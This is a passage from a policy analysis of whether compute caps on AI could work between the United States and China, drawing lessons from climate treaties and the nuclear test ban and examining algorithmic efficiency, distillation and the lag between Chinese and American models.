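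China filed the pledge with the UN in November 2025. It still stands, and China's next pledge is due in 2030. China looks less likely to keep its older promise on carbon intensity. To get from a 48.4 percent reduction to 65 percent, it had to cut intensity by about another third during the 2020s, but official yearly figures implied a fall of only about 8 percent in the first four years.

### The Senate's 95 to 0

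The Senate objected to the unequal duties before the Kyoto talks had finished. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records a 95 to 0 vote on July 25, 1997, with five senators absent, for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution advised the president not to sign any agreement that limited American emissions unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries "within the same compliance period". It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

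President Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but said it would not send the treaty to the Senate until developing countries also made commitments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty*. The administration never submitted it. President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, complaining that it exempted 80 percent of the world, including China and India.

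The senators were right about how fast China's emissions would grow. Its yearly carbon dioxide emissions passed America's around 2006, and by 2012, when Kyoto's first period ended, they were nearly triple their 1997 level. They are now more than twice the American total, although the United States still emits more per person and has emitted more over its history.

Obama could join the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote because countries' emissions targets under it were not legally binding. In the last hours of the talks, American lawyers noticed that the draft said developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets, and had the word changed to "should".

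US presidents could join or leave the Paris Agreement on their own authority. In 2017, President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw, and complained that China could go on increasing its emissions for 13 years. The withdrawal took effect in November 2020. President Biden rejoined three months later, but Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026. That month, Trump also announced that the United States would leave the 1992 convention. *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), published by China's State Council Information Office, complains that "a certain major power" has been abandoning international agreements.

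The Senate's condition was less strict than its reputation suggests. The Senate wanted developing countries to "limit or reduce" their emissions, so a binding limit on the growth of China's emissions could have met the condition, even if China's emissions rose while America's fell. The Senate objected to a period in which only the industrialised countries had obligations. A common ceiling on compute would avoid that objection because it would bind both countries from the start. The condition about economic harm would be harder to meet now that building data centres is a large part of American business investment.

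### The climate devices in compute terms

The simplest way to copy Kyoto would be to give China a later start date. The United States would stop adding compute at once, and China would stop some years later. Suppose the United States again starts with 70 units and China with 10, and the exemption lasts three years. If China's stock grew 1.5 times a year, it would have 34 units when the exemption ended. If it grew 3.3 times a year, the recent world rate, it would have about 360, or five times the American total, and no American government could accept a range that wide.

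Ending the exemption at a level of compute makes more sense than ending it on a date. The "graduation" that the United States once proposed for developing countries could work this way, with China free to grow until it reached 70 units, the present American stock. That ceiling would apply to both countries, and China would reach it in about 20 months if its compute grew at the world rate.

Unequal limits on growth would also work, and both sides could calculate the result in advance. If the United States could add 10 percent a year and China 50 percent, they would be level after just over six years. The limits would bind China from the start, as the Senate wanted in 1997. The growth rates and the stopping point would need careful design.

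A peak date would be a poor choice for compute caps. A country that has promised to stop adding compute in 2030, at whatever level it has reached by then, has every reason to build as fast as it can until that date. A later cut measured from the peak adds to the incentive, because 10 percent off 300 units leaves 270, while 10 percent off 100 leaves 90. The incentive is weaker in climate policy because an unneeded coal plant wastes money, whereas extra chips would give a country a lasting advantage over a rival that had stopped.

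Intensity targets transfer worst of all. If the limit were a fixed amount of compute per dollar of economic output, the two countries' relative limits would depend on how one compared their economies, and the governments would end up arguing over price statistics rather than power. At market exchange rates, the American economy is about 1.5 times the size of China's, so an American limit of 100 units would give China about 65. Adjusted for China's lower prices, the Chinese economy is larger, and China would get about 130.

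Intensity could instead mean compute per unit of AI capability, but then the target would have the wrong effect. A steelworks that emits less carbon per ton of steel does less harm for the same output, whereas a laboratory that needs less compute for the same capability can build a more powerful model with the chips it has, which a cap is supposed to prevent.

The last device is shared technology. In the climate treaties, rich countries promised to help poorer ones obtain clean technology, but 董 (2025) argues in *全球气候治理中的技术转移* that they have been unwilling to do so, citing intellectual property and the need to protect markets. 董 also argues that American attempts to cut technological ties with China have damaged the basis for cooperation, and that the UN's technology centre lacks money and completes few transfers. Rich countries were also two years late in meeting their promise to provide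 $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020. This record gives Beijing another reason to want any promised chips delivered when it signs an agreement.

Washington would have less reason to share advanced chips with China than it had to share clean technology, because the chips would strengthen a rival, while solar panels in China also reduce warming in the United States. Sharing methods for testing and controlling AI models would be more like sharing clean technology, since both countries benefit if neither loses control of its systems. But some of these methods also help developers build better models, so even this exchange would need limits.

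### What Beijing claims for AI

China has argued for several years that every country has a right to develop AI. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023) called for "equal rights to develop and use AI" for all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system. It also opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which evidently meant American export controls. In May 2025, Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, repeated that developing countries should be able to develop and use AI "on an equal footing" (Zhang, 2025, *China stresses commitment to promoting AI governance*).

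The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, comes a little closer to the climate treaties. It calls for respect for "developmental differences" and proposes that "leading countries in AI" help developing ones with infrastructure, laboratories and training. It also urges the world to build computing power and data centres faster, which is the opposite of a cap. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for help for poorer countries so that AI would not create "new historical injustice" (*Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, 2026).

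The initiative, the action plan and Xi's speech never mention common but differentiated responsibilities. The initiative calls for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules", and equal rules are hard to reconcile with unequal duties. The difference from climate diplomacy probably reflects what China wants in each case. In 1992 nobody was stopping China from burning coal, so it needed an exemption from future limits. In AI it already faces limits imposed by the United States, and an appeal to equality is a good argument for lifting them.

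The climate principle appears by name in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, who do not speak for the Chinese government, drew on contributors from Chinese companies and institutes and from foreign universities. In an appendix, they list the principle among the precedents for an inclusive forum on AI. They also propose dividing responsibility according to each country's development, technology and capacity to govern, with "technologically leading developers" responsible for assessing the risks of the most advanced models.

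China might not benefit much from that division, because it is a leading AI developer. In AI, it usually presents itself as a donor. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China has also said it will not seek new special treatment as a developing country in World Trade Organization talks, according to the State Council Information Office. If Beijing asked for a later start on compute limits, it would have to explain why it should be treated as a developing country there.

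These statements are a limited guide to how China would bargain with Washington. *Framing AI at the UN* (2026), a study published by the University of Łódź, finds that Chinese representatives at the UN mostly keep AI separate from their complaints about American power. They are addressing countries that want access to the technology, few of which have enough compute for a cap to affect them.

### A lead is not a debt

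The argument from past emissions does not apply to compute. The United States has produced about a quarter of all the carbon dioxide people have released from fossil fuels, and much of it is still in the air, harming countries that had no part in releasing it. The computation that trained a model in 2020 left nothing comparable behind. America's stock of chips gives it an advantage over China, but that does not mean it owes China compensation.

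China has a stronger grievance about the export controls, because the United States adopted them to hold it back. The obvious remedy would be to relax the controls. Letting China come under a cap later would do little if it still could not buy the chips to use the extra time.

One could also base unequal duties on present danger, as Zeng and colleagues do when they ask more of the leading developers. Whoever builds the most powerful systems creates most of the new risk and should do most to control it. This justifies stricter safety duties for American companies today, but it doesn't give China a right to build equally dangerous systems later. The world can emit only so much more before warming passes a given level, and governments can argue about how to share that amount. If an AI system becomes uncontrollable above some level of capability, there is no similar allowance to share, because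 the second country to cross that level creates the same danger as the first.

Of the reasons for unequal duties in climate diplomacy, the right to develop applies best to compute. The average American emits somewhat less than twice as much carbon dioxide as the average Chinese person. With 70 units of compute to China's 10, and about a quarter as many people, the United States has nearly thirty times as much compute per person. That gap supports guaranteed access to computing for hospitals, schools and ordinary businesses. It doesn't show how large a national limit should be, since equal compute per person would allow China four times as much as the United States, and the Chinese government could use many of the same chips for military purposes.

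Relative position also matters much more in a security race than in climate talks. If China burns more coal, Americans suffer some of the extra warming, but China gains no direct power over them. In the acceptance condition, a climate agreement has a large D, the value of reducing a shared danger, and V, the value of a country's position, depends mainly on its own prosperity. For compute, V depends heavily on how much the other side has. The climate convention also has nearly 200 parties, so a country that loses ground to one may gain on others, which is impossible in a deal between two rivals. Rivalry in climate talks was strong enough to unite 95 senators against a one-sided treaty, and rivalry over AI would probably be stronger.

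China began with an exemption from climate duties and accepted more of them as it grew, which might still reassure Washington. But China accepted them when they suited it. Coal smoke was polluting its cities, its factories came to dominate the world market for solar panels, and it promised an absolute cut in emissions only when they were at or near their peak. If China's compute caught up with America's, stopping there would bring it cleaner air at best and would mean giving up the chance to take the lead.

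## Would a cap on training preserve the leader's qualitative advantage?

Two countries can have the same amount of compute, and one can still have much better AI because it knows more about how to build it. A limit on large training runs would stop both from running the biggest experiments, but the leader would keep what it had learned from earlier ones. The negotiators of the 1996 nuclear test ban faced the same problem.

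### What a test ban leaves in place

By the usual count, the United States carried out 1,030 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715, China 45 and India six. The results still matter because weapons designers rely on computer simulations. A nuclear explosion is over in about a millionth of a second, at temperatures of tens of millions of degrees, and no laboratory can reproduce all of it. The simulations therefore contain some quantities that physicists can't calculate from theory alone. Designers adjust these until the simulation matches the measured results of past tests. Then they use the simulation to predict what they haven't tested, such as how a warhead will work when one of its parts is thirty years old.

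A country that has run many tests can check its settings against more results, so it is more likely to catch a wrong one. If each test were an independent measurement of the same quantity, the remaining error would shrink with the square root of the number of tests. Ten more tests would then reduce the error by 39 percent for a country that had done six, by about 10 percent for one that had done 45, and by half of one percent for one that had done 1,030. These figures are not exact, because real tests differ too much, but they illustrate why a ban hurts a state with few tests more than a state with many. India made this complaint in 1996, when it had tested only once.

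The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. Its stockpile stewardship programme, which Congress set up the following year, maintains and studies the warheads. Technicians take apart a sample of each type every year to look for cracks and corrosion. Physicists at Los Alamos set off mock warheads, with another heavy metal in place of the plutonium, and X-ray them as they implode. In tunnels in Nevada they compress real plutonium with explosives but stop short of a chain reaction, and at the National Ignition Facility in California they use lasers to fuse small pellets of fuel. The measurements improve the computer simulations, and the old tests remain the final check on those simulations. China has also built large lasers and supercomputers, but it has only 45 tests to check its simulations against.

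A test ban also holds back the leader, because its commanders are unlikely to rely on a new kind of warhead that is untested. In the 1980s American scientists worked on a missile defence weapon, an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, and they could not have finished it without tests. The Navy's next warhead, the W93, will use nuclear designs that earlier tests have proved.

How much this matters depends on when the test ban begins. By 1996, American warheads could already do nearly everything the armed forces wanted. A ban in 1955 would have held the United States back far more, because it had not yet built a hydrogen bomb small enough for a missile.

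### What the leader would keep

Suppose Washington and Beijing agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP, after American companies have trained several above that limit. The companies would keep at least six things.

| What the leader keeps | Does a limit on training runs affect it? | What else might |
|---|---|---|
| Models already above the limit | No | A ban on using them |
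| Training data that those models write | Hardly | A rule on which models may supply data |
| Records of past experiments | No | Nothing practical |
| Data from users | No | Nothing practical |
| Skilled staff | No | Nothing practical |
| More chips for running models | No | A cap on compute stock or data-centre power |

A treaty could order companies to delete the larger models, but nobody could check that they had. A model with a trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Daley points out that if inspectors discover a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model, they learn of the violation too late for the discovery to serve as a warning. A ban on using the models would be easier to enforce, at least against large-scale use, because serving many users takes a data centre.

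The larger models could also help train smaller, permitted ones by writing examples and marking answers. The treaty might count this work towards the limit, but it takes very little compute. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter to produce each token, a short piece of text. A trillion-parameter model would therefore use about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 0.2 percent of the limit, to write a trillion tokens. To have any real effect, a rule would also have to count the compute used to train the larger model. It would then restrict Chinese developers who train on the outputs of American models, too.

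Records of experiments are the closest thing in AI to the archive of nuclear tests. They include failed methods, which published papers rarely describe, so a rival may have to try them again itself. Anthropic treated such information as valuable when METR, an independent evaluator, examined its internal data from August to October 2026. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, explaining that it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

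American companies may have an advantage in user data too, though China also has a huge number of users. Chan notes that most of the best American models are available only through paid services, while many Chinese companies release their models' parameters, or open weights, for anyone to download. A company that runs its own model can see where the model fails and use that to train the next one, but it learns much less from copies that others run.

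### Progress without larger training runs

A developer can also get better results from an existing model by using more compute to run it. The model can reason at length before it answers, try a problem several times, or work as a team of agents. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in one attempt out of five, and a computer can check the answer. A developer with enough compute for two attempts will succeed 36 percent of the time. A developer with seven times as much compute can make 14 attempts and will succeed 96 percent of the time with the same model. The advantage is smaller if the model keeps making the same mistake or if nobody can easily check the answer.

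Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models that reason at length, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way. However, Epoch AI notes in a study of the acceleration that developers changed several things at about the same time. One change was heavier use of reinforcement learning, a form of training that a cap could count, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. The study found no acceleration on one of its four measures, a coding test in which models had only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools.

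Hardware for running models is improving quickly as well. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure accounts for memory and the connections between chips, so even a cap on the compute stock would miss much of this growth if it counted only operations per second.

AI can also speed up the research behind the next model. METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on tasks with clear answers (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) explains that other ways of analysing the tests give figures from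 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

METR studied Anthropic while the company's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, so this finding doesn't show that training compute no longer matters. Nobody has measured how fast a leading laboratory improves when its largest training run has to stay the same size.

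OpenAI published its own figures on its agents' research work in *Research acceleration* (2026) on November 18. In October the agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. A cap on training would make the first skill less valuable and the second more valuable. OpenAI had said in September that people still set its research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

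If AI agents speed up only the leader's research, its lead could grow quickly. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. If American developers made two years' worth of progress in the next year and Chinese developers made one, the lead would grow to the equivalent of 19 months at the old pace. If American developers made 1.4 years' worth, METR's lower figure, it would grow to about 12 months. The real difference should be smaller because Chinese laboratories use AI agents too. But Mink points out in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that a follower can't easily match the leader's early access to the newest models or its large budget for running them.

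Under a cap on training, the leader's researchers could still use their unreleased models on every available chip to look for better methods, and apply those methods in training runs below the limit.

### How knowledge reaches the trailing side

Secrets are harder to keep in AI than in nuclear weapons. Developers publish papers, researchers change jobs, and anyone can study an open-weight model. Chan reports that as many as half of the researchers represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022 were Chinese. Some of this knowledge flows from China to the United States. Chinese laboratories have published many of their methods for saving compute, and companies such as Airbnb build on Alibaba's Qwen models.

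Open weights may help China less than one might expect, because Chinese laboratories can't learn much about the American frontier from models they released themselves. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

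Distillation gives trailing developers more direct access to the leader's capabilities. The stronger model has already found good answers, so a developer who trains on them needs far less compute. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all accused Chinese developers or others of doing this on a large scale through networks of accounts that hide the user's identity. The three companies now share information to stop it.

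Chan told Congress that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain China's progress. Distillation also requires access to the stronger model, which a rival can't get if the owner keeps it private. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford's observation that AI companies have unreleased models stronger than their public ones. Under a cap, the leader could keep its above-limit models for its own staff, but it would give up the money it could earn by selling access to them.

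A cap would also give the trailing side more time to copy the leader's models. Today, a developer who distils an American model is copying something its owner may replace within months. If the largest models stopped improving, the copies could get steadily closer to them.

### How large is the gap between models?

The best Chinese model is well behind in the newest comparison, from December 2026. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each score 62. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scores 47 and ranks twelfth, according to 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*.

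Kimi's rank fell partly because Artificial Analysis changed its index in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more private questions. The same model had ranked fourth in the world under the previous version. 祁, who runs an AI company in China, thinks the new tests are fairer because finishing long, difficult work now matters more than answering questions. Private questions are also a better test of a model that may have learned from other models' answers to the public ones.

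Other comparisons from the same year make the two countries look almost equal. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index showed a gap of 2.7 percent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3 percent in October. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing the scale. On the Epoch index, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scores about 152, so a gap of 8 points would be only about 5 percent, but it is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

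The results also vary with the task. On its release in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website or program that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American testing institutes, found that the model's cyber capabilities were significantly below those of the latest leading models.

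A lag in months is easier to interpret, though it depends on how one measures it. Suppose American models scored 148 in January and 152 in May, and a Chinese model scores 150 in September. The lag is eight months if measured from the American model just below it and four months if measured from the one just above. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to draw a smooth line through each country's results and compare the lines, which would give about six months here.

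Most published estimates are close to Epoch AI's average of seven months, although its figures have ranged from four to 14. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months, and named the crackdown on distillation as one cause. All these estimates compare public models, so they exclude any that the American companies have not released. The best estimate seems to be a lag of seven to nine months, with a wider gap on the hardest work.

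### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The comparison with nuclear testing works well for the leader's records and skills. American companies have done more large experiments than Chinese ones. Under a cap, they would keep the results and could still learn from them by permitted means. As with a 46th nuclear test, one more very large run would probably teach a Chinese laboratory more than it would teach an American one.

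Secrecy protects the models themselves poorly, because they are easy to copy. AI companies sell their models' answers to anyone with an account, whereas the United States has never let outsiders query its archive of nuclear tests. A stolen model would also be more useful than stolen test records. A spy with the records would still need plutonium, a weapons factory and people who understood the data, but someone who stole the file containing a trillion-parameter model could run it on a few dozen chips that same day.

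A test ban and a training cap also forbid different things. A test ban stops a country from proving that a new weapon works, but lets it build as many of the old ones as it likes. A training cap stops a company from making a model above the limit. Below the limit, the company can test a new design as thoroughly as it wants, so it would never have to rely on an unproven one.

The leader would give up more under a training cap than the United States did by signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. American warheads were by then good enough for their purpose, but few people in the AI industry think today's models are. A cap now would be more like a test ban in 1955, when warheads were still improving quickly. That may be one reason the US government shows so little interest in a cap, even though American laboratories would start ahead.

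A limit on the size of training runs would also let the trailing side catch up in how much compute it used to train a model. If China assembled the 100,000 advanced chips that CSIS thought it could, and ran each at 40 percent of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, a Chinese developer could reach the treaty's limit of 10^27 FLOP in about 290 days. An American rival might still get a better model from the same compute, but its more lasting advantage would be the number of copies it could run, which a limit on training would not reduce.

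## Do more efficient algorithms loosen a cap for a country short of chips?

A cap on training compute limits how many operations go into a model, but developers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same number. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose an agreement limits every training run to 10^26 FLOP and efficiency then triples every year. After two years, a run at the limit would produce a model as good as one that would have taken 9 × 10^26 FLOP when the agreement was signed. The best legal model would be far more capable, even if everyone had complied.

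A cap would still slow AI down considerably. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that better algorithms raise the growth of effective compute to about tenfold. If a cap stopped the growth in physical compute but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year, or roughly a hundredfold over five years instead of a hundred-thousandfold. This estimate depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which nobody knows well.

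### How fast does efficiency improve?

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress from the training compute, release dates and test scores of existing models, by working out how much less compute later models need for the same score. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved every eight or nine months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. It attributed 60 to 95 percent of the overall improvement in models to larger training runs and the rest to algorithms.

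Later estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists central figures from 3-fold to about 20-fold a year. It gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. Few pairs of models are suitable for comparison, and a single odd pair can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4 came out, using about a fifth of the training compute. Extending that pace over a year would give a gain of more than 200 million-fold.

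*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three sources with similar halving times of six to eight months. But one is a guess by Dario Amodei, and another measures the falling price of running models, not the compute needed to train them.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tries to separate the progress that all developers share from the skill of particular companies. It compares the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. Meanwhile, the compute used for the top-scoring model grew about 5,000-fold, and compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance. Efficiency mattered far more for weaker models, and the compute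 that major developers needed to reach one low score fell 50-fold. Better algorithms have therefore done more to reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities than to create new ones.

The gain may also depend on how much compute a developer has. The 2024 estimate, extended over 2012 to 2023, implies that models became about 22,000 times as efficient. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of that gain by removing modern features from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Together, the features they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding improvements from other studies still left the total below a hundredfold.

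They then trained models of increasing size using the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. By Epoch AI's reading, it needed about a sixth of the LSTM's compute in runs of 10^15 FLOP and about a twenty-sixth in runs of 3 × 10^16. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the large runs of 2023 and could then explain a 3,360-fold efficiency gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of it came from two changes whose benefits depend on scale, the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

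This is a long extrapolation, because the largest models in the experiment had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI objects that such small runs may be weak evidence about runs 100,000 times as large. But if the finding holds, a country with less compute gains less from the same published method.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found that better data contributed much more than better model design to progress between 2019 and 2025. The data compared ranged from a small collection of web pages recommended by Reddit users to a far larger and more carefully filtered one. Patel and Han warn against concluding that the work on models hardly mattered. Anyone can download a good public dataset, so progress in data should spread more easily than chips. But some of the best data now comes from stronger models, through distillation and other methods, and the leader has more of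 those models.

### Who gains when everyone becomes more efficient?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect gives every developer, including the one that spends the most, a better model for the same money.

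Without a cap, the leader stays ahead even as algorithms improve. Suppose the leader has enough chips for a training run of 10^27 FLOP and the trailing side has enough for 10^26, and algorithmic efficiency triples yearly for both. The trailing side needs about two years to match the leader's first model. By then, the leader's run is equivalent to more than 9 × 10^27 FLOP at the original efficiency, and the ratio is still ten to one.

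A common ceiling of 10^26 makes efficient algorithms matter more, because the leader cannot respond to a rival's discovery by using more chips. If a Chinese developer finds a method that doubles efficiency, then without the ceiling the American advantage falls from ten to one to five to one, and returns to ten to one once the Americans copy the method. Under the ceiling, the same discovery puts the Chinese developer ahead by two to one until the Americans copy it. If China has only enough chips for half of a permitted run, the discovery makes the two sides level.

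Pilz and colleagues also conclude that ceilings help smaller developers catch up, but they mean ceilings on how well a model can perform a task. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so the richest developer has almost nothing left to gain and others can catch up as costs fall. A cap on FLOP, by contrast, doesn't stop the leader's models from improving. If both sides have the same algorithms, the trailing side still needs enough chips to reach the cap.

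Efficiency does even less to change a country's rank under a freeze on national stocks. If the United States holds 70 units and China 10, and efficiency triples for both, they have the equivalent of 210 and 30, which is still a ratio of seven to one. China could do three times as much as before. That would not satisfy a government that wanted to catch up, but it might satisfy one that wanted enough AI for its factories, hospitals and basic defence, much as Beijing judged its arsenal sufficient in 1996.

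### What DeepSeek's figures show

The Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This covered the final training of the model but left out salaries and the earlier research and trial runs. In early 2025, the figure made it seem that good algorithms could replace chips, and investors wondered why American companies were spending billions.

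It also left out the price of the chips. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 modified for the Chinese market. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, so a similar cluster would have cost around $64 million to buy.

The number of operations is a better measure of efficiency than the cost. The same proposal estimates that R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is very little for such a capable model, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, from later in 2025, took only about 5 × 10^24. American developers could evidently train good models at this scale too, and they also had the chips to train much larger ones.

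DeepSeek has since used more compute as well as better methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger V4 model was trained on 33 trillion tokens and uses 49 billion parameters for each one. The main stage of training therefore took about 10^25 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is more than twice the estimate for R1. DeepSeek judged the model to be three to six months behind the best American ones, but the American government's testers found a larger gap. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would have allowed DeepSeek a training run about ten times as large.

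Many of V4's savings come when the model is running. With an input of a million tokens, it needs 27 percent of the operations per token that its predecessor needed and 10 percent of the memory for storing what it has already read. These savings help a country short of chips by freeing hardware for other work, but they would not reduce the compute counted under a cap on training runs.

Which chips DeepSeek used is less clear. Fortune (2026) reported that the company said it had trained V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but Quartz (2026) noted that nobody outside the company knew how much of the work was done on Huawei's chips and how much on Nvidia's. DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

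Other developers give clearer evidence that China can train large models on its own hardware. In June 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) still described Chinese chips as good at running models but weak at training them. That month, the delivery company Meituan finished training its LongCat-2.0 model on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips, according to the *Global Times* report *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026). China Telecom then trained a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips.

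*TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes how China Telecom's engineers fitted their model to the 910C chip, which is good at multiplying large matrices but weaker at other calculations and at moving data in and out of memory. They gave the model 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, so that more of the work consisted of large multiplications. This raised training speed by about 10 percent. Chi and Xu report a total improvement of 15 to 30 percent from changes to the model and the training system, which is useful but small compared with a sevenfold gap in compute.

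### Did scarcity make Chinese developers efficient?

Chan told Congress that Chinese developers pursue efficiency "largely out of necessity". Many of their models use a design called mixture of experts, which activates only part of the model for each token. They have also found ways for a model to use only the most relevant parts of a long text, and they store the model's internal numbers with fewer digits.

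In December, Yan Junjie, who founded the Chinese company MiniMax, scored its new M4 model only 50 out of 100 and said that limited computing power had been the biggest constraint on building it. His team responded to the shortage by redesigning the whole system, which he said made it 55 times as efficient in two months. Most of that gain probably applies to running the model, since Yan credited changes such as using only about 0.2 percent of the data in its calculations. His low score shows that efficiency had not made up for the missing chips.

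This is good evidence that scarcity affects what Chinese engineers work on, but weaker evidence that it makes them more efficient than their rivals. Google researchers were using mixture of experts in very large models years before the export controls. In the comparison by Mertens and colleagues, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, while Microsoft, which has plenty of chips, got about 60 times as much as small developers. Microsoft's figure overstates its efficiency, because it specialised in small models trained on carefully made artificial data. The data also end in March 2025, before DeepSeek's latest work. Still, a company with plenty of chips can evidently be very efficient if it tries.

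### Does finding better algorithms take chips too?

A shortage of compute could also make better algorithms harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that helps only at large scale may look ordinary, or even harmful, in a small experiment. Conversely, many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and is quoted by Epoch AI. Epoch AI adds that training a model as weak as GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time.

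Researchers can find many modest improvements by experimenting on small models, and data work may need fewer very large training runs. Epoch AI observes that models improved during a recent year when training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the most likely explanation.

A cap on the size of training runs would reduce the leader's advantage in algorithm research, because neither side could legally test methods above the limit or use ones that work only there. But the leader could still run about seven times as many experiments below the limit, and would make about seven times as many discoveries if each experiment had the same small chance of producing a valuable one. Some of these discoveries would reach the rival, but American companies publish much less than they used to. A cap on the compute stock would reduce this advantage if it narrowed the ratio between the two countries,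 while a freeze would preserve it.

### A limit that loosens by itself

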